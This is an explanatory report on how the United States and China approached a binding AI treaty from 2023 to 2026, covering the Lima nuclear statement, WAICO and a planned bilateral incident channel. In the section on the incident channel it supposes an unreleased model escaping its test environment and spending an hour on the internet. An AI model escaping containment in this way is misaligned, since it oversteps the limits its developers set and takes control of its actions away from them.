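# US and Chinese positions on a binding international AI treaty

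## 2023 to 2024: first positions and the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

A binding AI treaty would be a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law about how governments, companies or armed forces build and use AI. The United States and China matter more to such a treaty than any other states because their companies build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and both have nuclear weapons.

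China and the United States set out their first detailed positions on AI in October 2023. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, and President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October. Over the next year, the two governments worked on UN resolutions and held one round of talks. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a single sentence affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

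### What makes an agreement binding

*International Agreements and U.S. Law* (Kirgis, 1997) explains that a treaty, under international law, is any agreement between states that they intend to have legal effect, whatever its title. US officials apply much the same test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a text counts as an international agreement only if both sides intend it to be legally binding, and a document with only "political or moral weight" does not count. The standard example of a text that fails this test is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 nations made promises about borders, human rights and much else without taking on any legal duty. Public promises of this kind are called political commitments, and a government that breaks one may lose trust but does not break the law.

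In US domestic law, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in international law. It refers to an agreement that the executive branch negotiates and signs, and that the president can ratify only after two thirds of the Senate consents. Ratification is the formal step by which a state that has signed agrees to be bound. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president makes it without that Senate vote, using authority from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements. A binding AI agreement would therefore not necessarily need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

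The choice is narrower for weapons. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section on arms control bars the executive branch from obliging the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. President Nixon used legislation for his 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic arms, though Mulligan lists arms control among the subjects that presidents have usually handled by treaty. A deal that kept AI out of some class of weapons would plausibly fall under this rule. It is less clear whether a cap on training commercial models would, since a chatbot is not obviously an armament. State Department officials would have to weigh factors such as the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice and what Congress prefers. No court has ruled on which agreements must go to the Senate.

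A political commitment needs no vote. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the Secretary of State must report significant ones to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). But Congress exempted instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so legislators might never see a commitment on military AI.

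Whether a text is legally binding is a separate question from whether it limits what AI developers or armed forces may do. States can ratify a convention that obliges them to cooperate and consult but places no limits on laboratories or armies. They can also make a non-binding promise to keep machines out of one particular decision. A text can be both binding and restrictive and still lack verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.

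### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, China's gathering for the countries in its overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented it the same day as an answer to risks that "require global response". Five days later China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows. No other state signed it. It states what China thinks everyone should do, and almost every paragraph uses the word "should".

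China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states early on that anyone who supplies AI products abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". That last phrase covers much more than election meddling. A government could use it against a foreign chatbot for answering questions about the country's politics too freely.

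China also says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China does not name the United States here, but it is clearly objecting to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips, a complaint Chinese officials would repeat at every later meeting. It also wants AI technology made public on open-source terms.

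The text contains more on safety than Western summaries tend to suggest. China proposes testing and assessment based on levels of risk, with different rules for different tiers and categories of system. It asks research and development organisations to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that outsiders can review, monitor and trace. It wants all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The text sets no thresholds or deadlines for these measures and names no inspector. Traceable systems would be useful for verification, but the text does not include a verification scheme.

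The institutional proposal is more cautious than it first looks. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". That is support for talking about an institution, with nothing on its powers, and the same text recommends a gradual approach, decisions by consensus and full respect for differences in national policy. (The organisation that China eventually founded, WAICO, came in 2026.)

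China did not ask for a binding treaty in the Initiative, nor for a cap on frontier models or a pause in building them. A cap would fit poorly with the demand for equal rights to develop AI, because a ceiling fixed in 2023 could have held back countries that were still catching up. But the paragraph on human control gives some support for a cap, since a system could become too capable for anyone to guarantee control of it. The Initiative does not resolve this tension.

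### Biden's approach: domestic rules, company promises and the UN

Biden first sought voluntary promises from companies. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to steps such as testing security before release and sharing information on risks, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reported. Eight more joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth company to join in summer 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). American firms made these promises to the American government, and China had no part in them.

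The executive order went further and had legal force inside the United States. In section 4.2, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to make AI developers report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical speed.

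A company above the threshold had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It did not need permission to train a model, and the section did not limit model size.

The reporting duty still matters for a treaty because a government that does not know who is training large models on its own soil cannot credibly promise another government that nobody is. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. To Beijing, that part must have looked more like surveillance of Chinese developers than safety policy. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and instructed officials to review everything done under it (Federal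 Register, 2025).

Biden's diplomats worked through the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind member states. The United States led a resolution in March 2024 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led one in July on helping other countries, especially developing ones, build their own AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's text. This was a courtesy at a bad moment in the relationship, but it required little of either government because neither resolution restricted either country's laboratories or armed forces.

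Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that government experts from both sides should meet about the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry or an armed service, so the meeting was poorly suited to settling questions about weapons.

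Each government then published its own account of the meeting, and both described a constructive exchange on risk. Watson wrote that the Americans had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) and wanted to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) does not mention misuse. It reports that the Chinese delegation called for a global framework with the UN as "the main channel" and objected to US "restrictions and repression" in AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the foreign ministry's version, found "very limited consensus" in it. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that the meeting had produced no decisions or joint statement, and that nobody had expected any.

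Some analysts still thought the meeting was useful because it had taken place. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, treated the Geneva meeting as a precedent and suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a next subject. It also warned that disputes over other issues could derail the talks. One reason for concern it cited was an estimate that China's stockpile had grown from 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in early 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal.

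### The Lima statement of 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on the sidelines of a Pacific summit in Peru, eleven days after Trump won the US election. They issued no joint document. The White House published one readout, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two texts the following day. The main Chinese readout is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed a few hours later.

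All three texts refer to "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders "affirmed" this need in the American readout and the Chinese overview, and "stressed" it in the main Chinese readout, but this difference probably means nothing. The differences in the surrounding text are more interesting.

| Subject | US readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
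|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control | Human control |
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Present | Present | Present |
| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

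The overview shows that Beijing had accepted the American lines on AI risk and military AI, but the ministry left them out of the main Chinese readout. Anyone who read only that readout would conclude that Beijing had refused them. The ministry's reason is unclear, but it may simply have been shortening the text, because the main readout gives far more room to Xi's views on Taiwan and on the state of the relationship.

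The line on military AI uses the phrase "prudent and responsible", which China had used about military AI in its Initiative thirteen months earlier. The phrase appears in the White House's own readout of the Lima meeting, which suggests that the Americans accepted Chinese wording, perhaps in exchange for the nuclear sentence. It is vague enough that no army would have to change anything to comply.

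The nuclear sentence is a political commitment by the tests for a binding agreement. The two presidents signed nothing, and they affirmed a need without accepting an obligation. The sentence does better on the second question than anything before it, because it rules out either state handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine.

How much the Biden-Xi statement rules out depends on how narrowly it is read, and a lawyer on either side would read it narrowly. Its sentence on nuclear weapons covers the decision to use them, not control of them in general, so the Reuters headline *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) is broader than the text. The sentence also does not contain the word "AI", though it appears in a paragraph about AI in every version.

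The Lima statement does not cover early warning or decision support, where AI seems most likely to enter nuclear command. In a crisis, an AI system that combines radar and satellite data could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a second system could rank a counterstrike as the best response. If a president with a few minutes to decide trusted both systems and ordered the strike, both governments would still have kept their commitment, because a human made the decision. The statement also does not cover conventional weapons, including autonomous ones that could start such a crisis.

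The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" would cover at least part of the example above. In Lima, Biden accepted narrower wording so that China would join the commitment.

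China had been reluctant to agree even to that much. In the White House transcript *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima said that Beijing had refused that autumn to join a text on AI and nuclear launches from a conference in Seoul, and asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether its position had changed. Sullivan did not dispute the premise. He declined to speak for Beijing and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. The Chinese texts give no explanation either. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that the Seoul text was multilateral and covered much else, while the Lima statement was one sentence agreed by two presidents.

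The statement was arguably mostly symbolic. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and if neither government meant to do so, promising not to changed neither one's plans. Neither side could check the other's compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the software inside a nuclear command system is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and neither government offered to show the other its own. Sullivan described the agreement as risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he said was about the number and location of weapons.

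He answered the charge by saying that "you need to start somewhere". The long-term danger he described was of two nuclear powers with strong AI industries that could not agree "on basically anything in those spaces". On this view, having a first agreement to build on matters more than its content, and there is some support for that. WUTC (2024), a public radio station, reported from Lima that China had never made this statement before, and China had recently turned down a similar one. *Reading between the lines*, an analysis of the readouts by Australia's Lowy Institute, found that the American one largely repeated the text from Woodside and that the nuclear sentence was the one notable development.

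The second argument seems stronger, though it is a prediction. A public promise by Xi himself makes it more awkward for Chinese officials to defend an automated launch system later, and it gives American negotiators agreed wording to build on when they ask for more, such as a rule on early warning. Biden was leaving office, however, so Trump would decide whether to ask. Trump could also ignore the Lima sentence from his first day, whereas a ratified treaty would have bound him until he withdrew from it. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he said, "No, obviously not."

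## January 2025 to July 2026: Washington rejects global governance and China founds an organisation

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, ending the requirement that American companies report their largest training runs. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A treaty could still have served that aim if it slowed a rival more than it slowed the United States. Over the next eight months his officials ruled out any international body with authority over AI, but they never ruled out a deal between governments.

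### The Paris summit, February 2025

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full account of the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The meeting was the third in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He argued that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off. He also warned governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, clearly referring to China, and gave surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples.

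About 60 governments, including China, India and France, signed the summit's closing statement. They endorsed AI that is inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe, and that does less harm to the environment. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British government spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The two governments seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons, since Britain wanted more substance on security and Vance wanted less governance altogether.

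Neither refusal changed anyone's legal position. The Paris statement was a political commitment with no limits on developers and no means of verification, so China gave up nothing by signing it. But American diplomacy had changed. Eleven months earlier, Biden's diplomats had recruited co-sponsors, including China, for a UN resolution that used much the same vocabulary.

### Two plans in one week, July 2025

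The two governments published rival plans three days apart. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, included a short passage on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It named the UN, the G7, the G20 and several others that had proposed frameworks for AI. The administration argued that too many of these efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. State and Commerce Department officials were to use the American position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and to counter authoritarian influence.

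That is less of a withdrawal than Vance's speech suggests. On the day the plan was published, Trump also ordered a programme to sell complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration told its own agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials apparently thought the risks worth measuring at home, but they did not want a body with Chinese members to decide how to respond to the results.

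On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual industry event that includes a diplomatic meeting. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable. Li warned that without cooperation AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies.

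China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan that day. The thirteen-point plan is more practical than the 2023 Initiative, with proposals on clean power, computing networks, shared data and technical standards. On safety, China repeated its call for risk-based rules and proposed sharing information about threats. It also backed the UN as the main channel for governance. Like the Initiative, the plan is non-binding and includes neither a cap on frontier models nor an inspector.

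### Kratsios and Trump at the UN, September 2025

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, told a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He proposed cooperation between sovereign states instead of what he called bureaucratic management.

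By then the administration had given three reasons for its policy: regulation would slow American companies, international bodies promoted agendas that Americans had not chosen, and China would use those bodies for its own ends. The first is a weak objection to the texts on offer, none of which restricted any company. The concern about China is stronger, since technical standards affect which products governments buy, but it is also a reason to take part in those bodies, as the Action Plan itself recommended.

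The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The offer seemed at odds with Washington's rejection of global governance. The convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments spent years drafting a protocol to add inspections, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Trump did not explain what data his system would examine or who would run it, but he said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

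The two speeches are compatible because Trump proposed using AI, under American leadership, to verify a weapons ban, and his proposal placed no duty on any AI developer. But he also accepted that a shared technical system could police a binding weapons treaty, and verifying limits on AI itself would require a government to accept the same idea. The proposal had so little detail that it is weak evidence the administration would accept such verification for AI.

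### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Delhi summit

Kratsios spoke a month after the General Assembly created two new bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 潘 (2025) wrote that the panel's forty experts would assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and present annual reports to governments at the Dialogue's meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, and the panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

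China had already endorsed both bodies in its July plan. Iraq's delegate also expressed China's interests in a speech for the "Group of 77 and China", a bloc of developing countries. The delegate asked for respect for sovereignty and a full role for developing countries in shaping the rules, both of which appear in the Chinese Initiative of 2023.

The United States let the resolution through without a vote. But in February 2026 it voted against the list of 40 experts for the panel, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. China and many American allies voted in favour.

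The panel seems unlikely to cost American companies anything. The administration may have been thinking about precedent, though this is a guess at its motives. UN climate scientists published their first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later, so a government that wants no AI treaty has some reason to oppose a scientific panel early. The panel went ahead anyway and issued a preliminary report in July 2026. In its summary, the UN's *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) promises an analysis without undue optimism or pessimism.

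India hosted the next summit in the series that February. In New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States then signed the closing declaration, as did China, the United Kingdom and dozens of other countries. India had focused the text on access to AI, skills and economic growth, with voluntary initiatives such as a charter on spreading the technology more widely.

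Washington signed the Delhi declaration a year after refusing the Paris statement. The declaration was no more binding than the statement, so legal force cannot explain the difference. Its content better suited an administration that wanted to sell AI abroad, and nothing in it suggested creating an authority over developers. Trump's officials were evidently willing to sign a joint text with China on those terms. China signed both texts, and neither imposed any burden on its developers.

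### What the WAICO agreement contains

Meanwhile China was recruiting members for Li's organisation, by now called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Xi promoted it to Pacific leaders at a summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. In June 2026 Beijing was still preparing the launch and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced it would join until representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

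The official summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development "healthy, orderly" and moving in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

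RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The organisation's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services.

Neither account covers WAICO's organs, voting rules or budget, or the number of ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force, and neither mentions any duty on members. The voting rules and funding matter a good deal for judging how far China controls the organisation. China could dominate if votes follow contributions, as they largely do at the International Monetary Fund, but it would formally have no more say than any other member if each state has one vote.

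The way Russia joined WAICO suggests that the organisation cannot give its members orders. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Acceptance has the same effect in international law as ratification. Under Russian law, however, parliament must ratify any treaty that hands state powers to an international organisation or makes its decisions legally binding on Russia. Mishustin acted by decree, so his lawyers presumably thought that the WAICO agreement did neither. If they were right, WAICO can still advise its members, train their officials and propose standards to them.

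The agreement is nonetheless a binding treaty for any state that completes the formal steps. It could bind its members to an organisation without limiting AI. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect in 1957, similarly bound its members to an agency without forbidding them to build nuclear weapons. That limit came in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which also required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections.

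Judging by its published aims and functions, WAICO resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency at its founding in 1957, but without the power the agency had from the start to inspect its own projects. WAICO sets no limits on the models that companies in member states train or the weapons that their armed forces buy, so there is nothing to verify.

Most of the signatories were not yet bound even to the organisation when China ratified the agreement. 全国人民代表大会常务委员会 (2026), the standing committee of China's legislature, approved it on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first state to ratify (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Guo counted 38 founding members, which at that point meant states that had signed, but he also described WAICO as still in preparation.

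### Who joined and who stayed out

*Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, lists all 29 original signatories. Eight more states signed in the last two days of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

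| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
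| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These 37 do not include the United States, the United Kingdom, any member of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also stayed out, as did India, the host of the Delhi summit, although its long-standing BRICS partners Brazil, Russia and South Africa all signed. Hardly any member apart from China therefore has companies near the frontier of AI, and even a WAICO with strong powers could not have limited the American laboratories.

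Members had practical reasons to sign. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Российская газета that taking part would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. Poorer states were probably attracted by the prospect of help from China. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The WAICO agreement does not oblige China to keep these pledges, and the training places average only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

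### Chinese influence and the place of the UN

From the start, journalists saw WAICO as a bid for influence. In 2025 Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the proposal as a counter to US-led rule-making and said it offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, described the new organisation as a push to shape global technology governance "outside the United Nations system".

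The argument that WAICO could give China influence rests mainly on standards. If officials from 38 governments agree in Shanghai on how to test an AI system or connect it to others, and China supplies most of the expertise, Chinese products will probably meet the standard first. American officials had made much the same complaint in their Action Plan. This remains a forecast because WAICO has not yet set any standards, and members could ignore any they disliked.

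The critics' best evidence on the UN is China's own conduct. China backed the UN from 2023 to 2025 as the place to work out global rules on AI, but then founded WAICO, an independent organisation with its headquarters in a Chinese city. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but does not answer to the UN's members.

China replies that the existing system has failed most countries. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argued that governance was fragmented and lagged behind the technology, and that developing countries had far too little say in it. Guo added that more countries were welcome to join. The complaint about representation is fair, because few developing countries belong to the G7 or the OECD. Fragmentation is a stranger argument for WAICO, which adds another forum where governments discuss AI. The UN had set up its own panel and Dialogue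 less than a year before the signing.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and did not treat WAICO as a rival. The next day he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence makes it harder to argue that China bypassed the UN. But he also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The UN's own Dialogue fits that principle better than WAICO does, because it is open to all 193 UN member states, while about a fifth of them had signed the Shanghai agreement by November.

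## 2026: direct talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump's officials rejected global governance of AI throughout 2025, but this did not rule out a bilateral deal. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further agreement, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but it does not appear in the Chinese readout.

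### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Much of what is public about AI at the Beijing summit comes from a television interview. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and he thought Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because of this lead.

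Non-state actors are an easy subject for two rivals because neither has to promise anything about its own conduct. Open models would be the hard part of such a protocol. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a criminal group can download one, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. The leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs on their own servers. An effective protocol would therefore place greater demands on Chinese companies. The protocol does not appear in the passages on AI that the two governments published in September.

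At their May summit in Beijing, the two sides agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to the South China Morning Post. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned competition over technology, and it listed AI among the subjects the leaders had discussed only lightly. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Little evidence in May contradicted that caution, since neither government had said what the talks would cover.

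### Bessent's proposal in New York

On 20 September in Manhattan, Bessent made a more definite proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side of the trade talks. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a channel for communication rather than anything resembling a treaty. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has asked Washington to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

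China's first response was noncommittal. Li Chenggang, its trade negotiator, told reporters the talks had been "not bad". Four days later the commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, apparently not counting the 2024 Geneva meeting, and would follow it up through the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026) added that He and Bessent had led the dialogue.

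Putting the economic team in charge of AI has advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, and the New York meeting was the eighth round of trade talks, whereas the Geneva experts never met again. But an argument over tariffs could now interrupt the discussion of AI. The foreign ministry also seems to have little say in the schedule. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said to ask the department in charge, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026).

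### The September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last night. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each, and the two passages match almost clause for clause. Both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

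The American and Chinese texts differ slightly in timing and names. In the American text, the two countries "established" the dialogue and the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed on establishing it and the exchange would occur "in November 2026". The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the State Council wrote "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference in terms would matter more in a treaty than in a press release, because a treaty would need one defined term. "Super intelligence" is a poor candidate because most researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability.

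Neither text creates a legal duty. The governments published parallel statements, as they had after Lima, and promised to exchange views and set something up. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis, that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House list, published a few hours later, does not really contradict them.

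Trump did not present the channel as a step towards limits, saying at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China also kept its position. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

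### What the incident channel would need

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for the channel than the Cold War red telephone, to which some commentators likened it. The two states agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The agreement was binding, and officers on either side could tell roughly which events it covered.

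Suppose an American company finds that an unreleased model escaped its test environment and spent an hour on the internet, with no known damage. Officials would need a definition of an incident to know whether an escape without damage counts, and whether the channel also covers a criminal who misuses a model already on sale. They would need a threshold for how serious the event must be, and how sure they must be of the facts, before they call Beijing. Someone there would have to answer at any hour and understand the report. The two sides would also need a procedure for what follows, such as how soon the receiver replies, what it may ask, and whether it may publish what it learns.

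Very few details of the alert channel are public. Bessent gave a rough threshold for alerts when he spoke of national security events, but Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

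The most detailed description of what remained to be settled came from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster. In it, a person involved on the Chinese side said the two governments had left the specifics for November because time had been very short in September. The article proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report.

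The last item, a penalty for silence, goes further than anything Bessent has described publicly. It would turn a courtesy into something close to an obligation, and each side would need a way to detect when the other had stayed silent. The penalty is still only a suggestion in a media account. Beijing may have used the account to test the idea, or the writers may have been offering their own thoughts.

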